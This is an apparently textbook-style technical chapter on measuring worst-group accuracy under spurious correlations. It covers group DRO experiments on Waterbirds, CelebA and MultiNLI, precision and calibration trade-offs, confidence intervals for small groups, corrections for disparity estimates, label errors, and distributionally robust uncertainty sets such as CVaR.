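When groups are weighted by their training proportions, a one-point gain on the largest group raises the average 62 times as much as a one-point gain on the smallest. Worst-group accuracy depends only on the group with the lowest accuracy. A classifier that scored 60% on all four groups would have the same worst-group accuracy as this one but would be far less useful, so most papers also report an average. Adjusted accuracy is the better score to report alongside worst-group accuracy when nobody knows the mix of groups the classifier will face, because it doesn't depend on the group proportions of either dataset.

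### The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues

Much of the current practice goes back to the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds, in which Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA the spurious attribute is gender, and blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one of these words appears. The three labels, each with and without negation, give six groups, and the smallest is entailment with negation, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, on this task and made their own split of the data so that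 the rare groups had enough test examples.

They compared ERM with group DRO, which trains against the worst mixture of the groups. That mixture is always the single group with the highest average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it, multiplies the group's weight by an exponential of the loss on that example, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence.

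With standard settings, group DRO did no better than ERM. It also fitted almost every training example, so hardly any loss remained for the group weights to act on. The researchers then used two methods to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One was to strengthen the L2 penalty, a term that grows with the squares of the network's weights, by raising its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was to stop training early, after one pass through the data instead of 300 or 50 for the image networks, and after three passes instead of 20 for BERT.

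| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard: average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| ERM, standard: worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| ERM, strong penalty: worst group | 21.3% | 37.8% | no benefit |
| Group DRO, strong penalty: worst group | 84.6% | 86.7% | no benefit |
| ERM, early stopping: worst group | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping: worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

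Regularisation, the general name for such restraints on fitting, helped group DRO but made ERM worse on the image datasets. A network that can't fit every training example has to get some wrong, and ERM keeps its average loss lowest by leaving the errors in the rare groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

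Average accuracy changes little when accuracy on a small group falls. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so if accuracy on that group falls from 60.0% to 6.7%, the average weighted by training-set proportions falls by only 0.6 points. Average accuracy stayed high throughout these experiments, and with early stopping it was one to three points lower for group DRO than for ERM.

Even with the strong penalty, the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO was less accurate on test images than on training images, by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss during training, where n_g is here the group's number of training examples and C is a constant that they tuned. This term increases the loss most for small groups, so the algorithm gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose by a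 further 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points on CelebA. If C was too large, performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

Sampling every group equally often, a simpler remedy than group DRO, came close to it on the image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, in both average and worst-group accuracy. The researchers also gave group DRO the wrong groups for CelebA, replacing gender with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, for 64 groups in all. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, below the 86.7% with the correct groups but far above ERM's 37.8%.

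### Worst-group accuracy as a form of recall

When a group is a combination of label and attribute, its accuracy is a recall. The 60% accuracy for waterbirds on land is the probability that the classifier answers "waterbird" when shown a waterbird on land. A user of the classifier usually wants to know instead how likely a "waterbird" answer is to be right. This probability is the precision for "waterbird", the number of correct "waterbird" answers divided by the number of all "waterbird" answers.

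In the worked example, the classifier correctly answers "waterbird" for 385.2 + 609.9 = 995.1 test images. It wrongly gives that answer for 1% of the landbirds on land and 20% of the landbirds on water, which is 22.6 + 451.0 = 473.6 images. Precision is 995.1 / (995.1 + 473.6) = 67.8%, so about a third of its "waterbird" answers are wrong.

Suppose the developer now lowers the score that the classifier needs before it answers "waterbird", without retraining the network. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% for waterbirds on land and from 95% to 98% for waterbirds on water, but it falls from 99% to 93% for landbirds on land and from 80% to 72% for landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy improves from 60% to 72%. Correct "waterbird" answers rise to 1,142.8 and false ones to 789.3, so precision falls from 67.8% to 59.1%.

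Precision also depends on how common the class is. If π is the share of waterbirds in the data, r their recall and f the share of landbirds that the classifier calls waterbirds, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the original example, r is 77.5%, f is 10.5% and π is 22.2%, which again gives a precision of 67.8%. If only 5% of the birds were waterbirds, with the same mix of backgrounds, precision would fall to 28.0%, but worst-group accuracy would still be 60%. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the group proportions, which is useful when those proportions may change, but it also means that a user cannot tell from the score whether false alarms are a problem for a rare class.

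### The precision trade-off in a large benchmark

In the largest of these comparisons, Yang and colleagues examined how worst-group accuracy relates to other scores. They ran 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets: six of images, two of text and four of medical records or X-rays. The algorithms included ERM, group DRO, several ways of rebalancing classes, and methods that retrain only a network's last layer. For each algorithm they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. They did this with group labels available for both training and validation, for validation only, and for neither, training over 10,000 models in total. Most earlier papers reported little beyond average and worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues also reported precision, adjusted accuracy, calibration and other measures, and used the same models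 to compare methods of model selection.

Across models, adjusted accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy. Worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class, tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. Yang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but in their full tables the trade-off depends on the dataset. The figures below are for models trained and selected with group labels.

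| Dataset | ERM: worst group | ERM: worst precision | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO: worst precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 61.5% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 57.8% | 70.6% | 49.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 60.7% | 78.6% | 70.9% |

On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points but lowered precision by 15 points. On Waterbirds, it raised both. A likely explanation is that both kinds of error on Waterbirds have the same cause. A network that relies on the background misses waterbirds on land and mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds, so correcting that reliance raises both recall and precision. In CelebA, non-blond people outnumber blond people by more than five to one. Training that makes the network predict "blond" more often recovers the blond men but also causes it to mislabel many non-blond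 people as blond.

One method in the benchmark, MMD, showed the opposite pattern on CelebA. Its worst-case precision was 90.1% and its average accuracy 92.5%, but it classified only 24.4% of its worst group correctly. Neither score can replace the other, and which error is worse depends on the use. A screening programme can accept low precision if it follows every positive result with a cheap second test, but not if the next step is surgery.

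Calibration results were similarly mixed. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was higher with group DRO than with ERM on CelebA (8.0% versus 3.3%) but lower on Waterbirds (9.1% versus 12.9%).

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Methods have improved a good deal since 2019. Jo and colleagues compare 12 of them in an October 2026 paper. The table lists some of these, with each method's average accuracy in brackets.

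| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% (92.7%) | 89.3% (92.6%) | 69.0% (89.9%) |
| PDE | Training and validation | 90.3% (92.4%) | 91.0% (92.0%) | 71.5% (86.3%) |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7% (93.3%) | 85.0% (95.2%) | 72.9% (90.9%) |
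| POTER | Validation | 90.9% (92.7%) | 90.4% (91.2%) | 71.0% (89.9%) |

POTER, the authors' own method, builds a reference set from the rare groups in the validation data and weights each training image by how well it fits that set. On Waterbirds, where a weight of 1 would mean no change, the average weights were 6.32 and 10.19 in the two minority groups and 0.31 and 1.87 in the two majority groups. A network then trains once, in the ordinary way, on the weighted images. The method needs no group labels for the training set, but it still relies heavily on the validation labels, and there are few of them. *SwordBench* (2026) reports 133 waterbirds on water in the Waterbirds validation set, and by design there are as many on land.

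Park and colleagues report similar worst-group accuracies for SCER, with 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. SCER uses training group labels and penalises differences in a class's features across backgrounds. It reached 86.7% on MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Wang and colleagues report a mean worst-group accuracy of 87.0% over their benchmarks, up from 83.9% among earlier methods with the same access to group labels. The best methods reach about 91% on Waterbirds and CelebA but only about 73% on CivilComments.

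These figures depend on correct training labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% and POTER from 90.9% to 85.3%. Wrongly labelled images have high losses, so a method that concentrates on high losses also concentrates on these images. The original Waterbirds data also contain some wrong labels, and any in a test group would keep even a perfect classifier below 100% accuracy on that group.

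The scores also depend on whether the training set contains every group. Group DRO can increase the weight only of groups that appear in the training set. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% with the full training set to 27.6% after the researchers removed the two minority groups.

High benchmark scores also do not carry over to networks trained without special methods. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) includes simple classifiers built on fixed models. The Waterbirds classifier was right on 97.3% of landbirds on land but 56.5% of waterbirds on land, much like ERM in 2019. The CivilComments classifier had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, which means it marked more than half of them as toxic.

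A model's pretraining can affect its worst-group accuracy more than the method used to train it afterwards. Yang and colleagues varied the data and procedure used to pretrain one architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B. With plain ERM on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 39.6% for a version pretrained on two billion image-text pairs and 82.7% for one pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with their hashtags. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across the experiments. The paper warns against comparing its results directly with published values, because it retrained only the last layer and used its own pooled evaluation set.

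Rankings of methods call for the same caution. Published worst-group accuracies for group DRO on Waterbirds include 78.6% from Yang and colleagues, 82.2% from the background-swapping paper and 90.7% in Garg and colleagues' table. That 12-point spread is far larger than the differences between the leading methods. For example, SCER's 91.2% and POTER's 90.9% differ by 0.3 points, or about two photographs in a test group of 642 waterbirds.

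## Estimating a small group's accuracy and testing whether a gap is real

A difference of two photographs between two training methods could easily be due to chance, because a different sample of 642 waterbirds would typically have changed each method's score by about a percentage point. Every group accuracy measured on a test set is an estimate with this kind of sampling error. The worst group is often the smallest, so worst-group accuracy tends to be the least certain figure in a table of results.

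### Standard errors and the Wilson interval

If a classifier is right on a share a of n independent test images from a group, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed accuracy and the true accuracy. In about 95% of samples, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy, so that range serves as a 95% confidence interval. For 60% accuracy on 642 images, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 642), or 1.9 points, and the margin is ± 3.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

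The simple interval breaks down in very small groups and near 0% or 100%. If a classifier is right on all ten images of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error at each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of at the observed one. It contains every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed accuracy. With z = 1.96, its limits are

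[a + z²/2n ± z √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For ten correct answers out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. The statistical toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), which tests medical-image models by group, uses this interval for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

The next table gives both intervals for several real group sizes at 60% accuracy. The CelebA figure comes from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025).

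| Group | Images | Simple margin | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | ±3.8 points | 56.2–63.7% |
| Blond men, CelebA test set | 180 | ±7.2 points | 52.7–66.9% |
| Waterbirds on land, validation set | 133 | ±8.3 points | 51.5–67.9% |
| Waterbirds on land, test set without balancing | about 64 | ±12.0 points | 47.8–71.1% |

Both formulas assume that the examples are independent. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a comparison of five commercial speech recognisers on Black and white men and women. The data consisted of 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers, and a recogniser's errors on one speaker's snippets are likely to be correlated. The researchers found strong evidence that race and gender had a joint effect beyond the sum of their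 separate effects when they treated the snippets as independent. When they first averaged the errors over each speaker's snippets, the intervals became much wider and the evidence for a joint effect disappeared. The same problem arises when a test set contains several scans of one patient.

### The bias of the minimum

Suppose ten groups have 50 test images each, and the classifier's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. The standard error in each group is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points. The observed accuracies scatter around 80%. The lowest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.54, so the lowest observed accuracy averages about

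80 − 1.54 × 5.7 ≈ 71%.

A tester would typically report a worst group nine points below the rest when no group is worse than any other.

The lowest observed group accuracy is always biased downward as an estimate of the lowest true accuracy. It can't be higher than the observed accuracy of the truly worst group, which is right on average. The bias grows with the number of groups. If every group has 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest observed accuracy averages about 74% for four groups and 66% for a hundred.

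The bias shrinks when one group is far below the others. In the invented Waterbirds classifier with accuracies of 99%, 80%, 60% and 95%, chance would almost never make another group the lowest, so the bias is negligible. Training to raise the worst group's accuracy brings the accuracies closer together, which increases the bias. If all four Waterbirds groups had a true accuracy of 91%, the lowest observed accuracy could average up to 1.2 points below that, which is more than the difference between the leading methods.

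One remedy is to pick the worst group using half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. This removes the effect of bad luck in the selection, as it does for groups found by searching, but leaves half as many images for the measurement. If the chosen group is not actually the worst one, its accuracy overstates the true minimum. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, needs a separate correction.

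### Correcting measures of disparity

The measured gap between the best and worst groups tends to be too large, because sampling error raises the best score and lowers the worst. In the example with ten equal groups, the gap averages about 2 × 1.54 × 5.7, or 17 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this gap and five other summaries of disparity, including the ratio of the highest to the lowest score and the variance across groups. All six overstated the true disparity. This bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. A model that is equally accurate for everyone will seem to vary more by language than by age if the same people fall into 40 language groups and 15 age groups.

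For the variance, Lum and colleagues give an exact expression:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of SE² over the groups.

A tester can therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and report zero if the result is negative. If ten groups of 50 examples all have a true accuracy of 80%, the average squared standard error is 0.0032, which on average equals the observed variance.

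A common way to compute a confidence interval for the corrected variance is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from each group's data with replacement, recomputes the variance on each and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the original data, so Lum and colleagues subtract a larger amount from each bootstrap result. That amount is the average over groups of 2a(1 − a)/n − a(1 − a)/n², where a is the group's accuracy in the redrawn sample.

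They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50. When all groups had a true accuracy of 80%, the intervals with no correction and with the single correction never contained the true variance in 1,000 runs, while the double-corrected intervals contained it in 99.7%. When true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%, the intervals contained the true variance in 15.4%, 67.6% and 94.9% of runs, respectively. For a real classifier that predicted income from census records, sensitivity seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups when no correction was used, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

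### Pooling information across groups

These corrections apply to summaries over many groups and do not improve the estimate for any one group. Herlihy and colleagues describe a set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and six Hispanic women over 80. Accuracy measured on six patients is a very unreliable estimate by itself, but results for other women, other patients over 80 and other Hispanic patients may help to predict the group's accuracy.

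The simplest way to use other groups is to pull each group's figure towards the overall mean m:

estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (a − m),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across groups. Suppose m is 80%, τ is 5 points and a group's observed accuracy is 60%. With 25 images, and a standard error of 8 points based on the overall accuracy, the weight on the group's own result is 0.28 and the estimate is 74.4%. With 642 images, the weight is 0.91 and the estimate is 61.8%.

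Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, also takes account of which attributes the groups share:

1. Compute each group's accuracy separately. Estimate its variance as σ²/n, using one σ for all groups, because a variance estimate from a handful of examples is itself unreliable.
2. Describe each group by a list of features: its value on each attribute, its full combination of attributes and, optionally, averages of other variables such as earlier hospital visits.
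3. Fit a linear model that predicts the group accuracies from these features. The fit minimises the squared errors, each divided by the group's variance, plus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients.
4. Choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest. The model's predictions are the new estimates.

With λ at zero, the method returns the separate group accuracies. With a very large λ, it gives every group the same weighted average.

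*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar idea. It treats a group's true error rate as a sum of effects, for instance one shared by everyone, one for sex, one for age and one for the combination of the two. It assumes that each kind of effect is normally distributed around zero with its own spread. Given the spreads, a standard formula combines these assumptions with the observed group averages, giving more weight to the averages of larger groups. SureMap chooses the spreads with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the squared error of the result from the same data, so no data need to be held back. When several customers test the same model, SureMap can also set a starting point for each customer from the others' group averages.

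Both papers checked their estimates by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing the results with the full-data values. Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions. Structured regression had much lower errors than averaging each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without losing coverage. Two older methods that pull estimates towards the mean were about as accurate but lacked an established way to compute intervals.

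SureMap did better than structured regression on hospital and census data and about equally well on speech data. Its largest reported gains came from sharing results between customers. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian data and treated 49 other states and Puerto Rico as 50 customers. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's error in a typical state was about half that of separate averages, and it was lower in all but two states. On each of 20 sets of speech recordings, SureMap reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

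Khodak and colleagues warn that pooling biases estimates towards less disparity. This is a serious drawback when the aim is to find the worst group, because pooling can't distinguish a small group whose true accuracy is low from one that scored low by chance. If the true accuracy of the 25-image group above is 60%, the pooled estimate is 14 points too high.

Spurious correlations are an especially bad case because the classifier fails on a combination of attributes. In the invented Waterbirds classifier, adding separate effects for bird and background to the mean of 83.5% predicts an accuracy of 83.5 − 6 − 4 = 73.5% for waterbirds on land, but the accuracy for that group is 60%. Both methods include a term for the combination, but they shrink it heavily when the group is small. A tester should therefore publish the group's separate accuracy and its interval next to any pooled figure.

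### Testing many gaps at once

For two separate groups, the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the interval around the gap excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that it would take 11,903 examples to confirm that a system for working out whom a pronoun refers to scores five points higher on sentences with stereotypical gender roles. That is almost four times the size of WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose, which was only large enough to confirm gaps of 9.75 points or more.

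That calculation is very cautious because it assumes the largest possible variance and uses Bernstein's inequality, which doesn't require a normal distribution. When Ethayarajh checked it on real data, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time. With the ordinary standard error, two equally large groups and accuracy around 80%, about 980 examples in total are enough for the 95% interval around an observed five-point gap to exclude zero. A tester needs about 2,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap.

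A permutation test is an alternative that works for many other scores. Sutariya and Petersen use this version:

1. Compute the gap between two groups and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the examples at random and compute the same ratio again. Repeat this many times.
3. Take the share of shuffles with a ratio at least as large as the original. This is the p-value, and a small one means that chance rarely produces such a gap.

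Dividing by the standard error matters for scores other than accuracy. Without it, a small p-value may mean only that the groups differ in some other way, such as the spread of the model's outputs.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5%. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the first two are below their limits of 0.01 and 0.0125, but the third exceeds its limit of 0.0167. The last three gaps therefore count as unconfirmed, although two of them would have been significant if tested alone.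 Each additional group makes the limits stricter and real gaps harder to confirm.

Sutariya and Petersen limit the number of tests by comparing each group only with the examples that differ from it on every attribute. Women under 25, for example, are compared only with patients who are neither female nor under 25. This can hide a spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, it would compare waterbirds on land with landbirds on water, and a classifier that uses only the background gets both groups completely wrong. It gets the other two groups, which would be compared with each other, completely right, so the tests would show no gap. Comparing each group with all other images avoids this problem.

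### Base rates and difficult cases

A gap that survives these tests is probably real, but the model may not be the cause. When a group contains both positive and negative cases, its accuracy depends on its base rate π, the share of positives:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% in every group, its accuracy is 94.5% in a group where 2% of patients are ill and 90.0% in a group where 20% are.

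Sutariya and Petersen found this pattern in a network they trained to recognise malignant skin lesions. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, but the differences mostly followed the groups' base rates. The groups did not differ significantly in AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the AUC used earlier for chest X-rays. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold on the model's score. The area under it depends on neither the base rate nor the threshold.

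AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can also miss a gap that affects patients. In their second study, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network on chest X-rays and examined the label "no finding". Its specificity, here the share of patients with a finding whom the network did not mark as clear, differed significantly between racial groups. AUROC did not differ significantly, and the ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar. The same threshold fell at different points on the two curves, so the network missed disease more often in some groups than in others. Changing the threshold might fix this without retraining. The test set had only 1,757 images for five racial groups, so the lack of a significant difference in AUROC is weak evidence that AUROC was equal across groups.

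Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of label and attribute removes the effect of base rates, but one group's cases may still be harder to classify. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups when their data differ. Suppose the best possible model is right on 95% of clear scans and 70% of blurred ones, in every group. Its accuracy is then 92.5% for a group with 10% blurred scans and 82.5% for a group with 50%. No classifier can close that ten-point gap by doing better on the second group's scans, but a better scanner might close it by producing fewer blurred ones.

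Pfohl and colleagues propose a check for such cases. The tester reweights the whole population so that its inputs have the same mix as the group's, measures the model's performance on the reweighted data, and subtracts the result from its performance on the group. In the scan example, a population with half its scans blurred would also have an accuracy of 82.5%, so blur accounts for the whole gap. On census data, differences in inputs accounted for more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

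A poorly trained model can pass this check. If a classifier gets only 55% of blurred scans right in every group, no gap remains after the adjustment, even though better training would help the second group most. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary group scores. Another model doing better on the same images is more direct evidence that the first model could be improved. ERM's 60% on the worst Waterbirds group can't be due to difficult photographs, since group DRO reached 84.6% or more on them with the same architecture.

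### Variation between training runs

The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from which test images were sampled, for one trained network. Worst-group accuracy also changes when the same network is retrained with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights and the order of the examples. Jo, Kim and Chae trained each method three times. In one experiment they used only blond men without glasses for training and only blond men with glasses for testing. The average accuracy of PDE, one of the methods compared earlier, varied by ±0.4 points between runs, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.3% ± 11.2, so a single run would have been a poor estimate of the method's worst-group accuracy.

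Papers often report only the variation between runs, which can make a result look more precise than it is. For example, Jo, Kim and Chae list group DRO at 90.6% ± 0.2 on the ordinary Waterbirds data. All runs share the same 642 test images, so averaging over more seeds doesn't reduce the sampling margin of about 2.3 points.

### Wrong labels in small groups

Larger samples and more seeds don't fix wrong labels. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some landbirds in Waterbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names. Some background photographs already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed these pictures, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the 60% originally published. The corrected labels alone may not explain the whole difference,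 because the researchers also removed images and trained new networks. Yang and colleagues measured 69.1% for ERM even without the corrections.

Jo, Kim and Chae identify the three affected species as the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. If the 200 species share the 5,794 test images equally, these three account for about 87 images, including about 43 of the 642 "waterbirds" on land. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would then score about 93% on that group. The leading methods score 91%, close to this limit, although a network can exceed it by learning the wrong labels, which are also in the training set.

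The errors also reversed a result. Jo, Kim and Chae built a harder version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Group DRO scored 91.7% on the harder version and 90.6% on the ordinary one, but they had corrected the three species only in the harder version. With the same correction, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the ordinary version.

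Label errors are especially likely to distort the measured accuracy of a rare group, because mislabelled examples from a common group can make up much of it. CelebA's test set has 7,535 men labelled as not blond and 180 labelled as blond. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, about 75 of those 180 labels would be errors. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, flipped up to 30% of test labels at random. On every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Real label errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found wrong or unclear labels on 10.5% of the documents overall but on 31.3% of those in the category "letter", mostly because of confusion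 with memos. The highest rate for any category was more than twenty times the lowest, so a category may have the lowest accuracy only because it has the worst labels.

As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, on difficult image benchmarks, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images with suspect labels. On a sample from one benchmark, accepting either the original or a corrected label raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. Scoring this way can never lower a model's accuracy, and neither can rechecking only the images it got wrong. For a small group, experts can often relabel every image without seeing the model's answers, which also catches wrong labels that the model happened to match.

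## Worst cases over groups nobody has named

Measuring a model's accuracy on a group requires knowing which examples belong to the group. Without that knowledge, a tester can specify how the data might change and compute the model's worst result over every such change. For example, the tester might assume that any fifth of the current inputs could make up all future inputs. The worst result covers groups that nobody has listed, but it depends heavily on which changes the tester allows. One natural choice gives a score that ranks models exactly as average accuracy does.

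### The DRO objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the general theory of such worst cases. For a model f, the quantity of interest is

worst-case loss = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(f(x), y)],

where E_Q is the average over data drawn from the distribution Q. The uncertainty set 𝒬 contains every distribution that the model should be able to handle. A developer who trains with DRO looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss. A tester already has a model and only needs to compute the maximum. With zero-one loss, that maximum is the highest error rate under any distribution in the set.

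In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They call the uncertainty set an "ambiguity set", as does much of the literature.

Worst-group accuracy is a special case. Suppose the data consist of m known groups with distributions P₁, …, P_m, and let 𝒬 contain every mixture Q = Σ_g q_g P_g, where the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to one. If R_g is the average loss in group g, then

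E_Q[loss] = Σ_g q_g R_g.

The loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and it equals the highest when all the weight is on that group. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore max_g R_g, the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues reach the same result by noting that a linear function of the weights has its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed weights, where all the weight is on one group.

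The invented Waterbirds classifier had error rates of 1%, 20%, 40% and 5% on the four groups, so the worst mixture consists entirely of waterbirds on land and has an error rate of 40%. Knowing something about the future mix lowers this figure. If waterbirds on land will never exceed 10% of the images, the worst mixture is 10% waterbirds on land and 90% landbirds on water, with an error rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%.

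### Sets that need no group labels

A divergence ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. On a test set of N examples, each member of the ball is a list of weights r₁, …, r_N that average one, and the limit on how uneven they may be is

(1/N) Σᵢ φ(rᵢ) ≤ δ,

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. For the Pearson version, the worst-case loss has a simple form as long as δ is small enough to keep the weights from becoming negative. It is the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the losses.

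Reweighting can't produce an image that is missing from the test set. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) raises this as a shortcoming of divergences such as Kullback–Leibler. Anything with zero probability in the observed data has zero probability throughout the ball. A Wasserstein ball avoids this restriction because it measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other:

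W_p(Q, P) = min over γ of (E_γ[c(z, z′)^p])^(1/p).

Here γ is a plan that matches the probability in Q with the probability in P, and c is the cost of moving an example from z′ to z. As p goes to infinity, the distance becomes the longest single move in the best plan. The ball of radius ε then contains every distribution that results from moving each example by at most ε. The worst-case loss over this ball is the average, over the test examples, of the highest loss within ε of each one. If c measures distance in pixels, a small move may add faint noise, but if c measures distance in a network's features, a small move may change the pose or species.

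The third kind of set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Formally, Q belongs to the set if the data's distribution P can be written as aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a of at least α and some other distribution Q′. No example can then have more than 1/α times its original weight. The worst choice gives this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses, so the worst-case loss is the average over the worst fraction α, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

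CVaR_α = min over η of {η + (1/α) E[max(loss − η, 0)]}.

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest.

A group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data is itself one of these subpopulations, so its loss can't be higher than CVaR. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced the JTT method compared earlier, uses this bound to justify CVaR when the groups are unknown, with α close to the smallest group's share of the data. CVaR is also the limit of the worst-case losses over one family of divergence balls.

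### An example with five strata

Suppose a tester sorts test photographs by brightness into five equal-sized groups, and a classifier has error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 28% on them. The average error rate is 10%. The worst subpopulation the tester can form from these groups depends on the minimum size allowed.

| Minimum share α | Worst subpopulation | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Worst stratum | 28% |
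| 0.4 | Worst two | (28 + 10) / 2 = 19% |
| 0.6 | Worst three | (28 + 10 + 6) / 3 = 14.7% |
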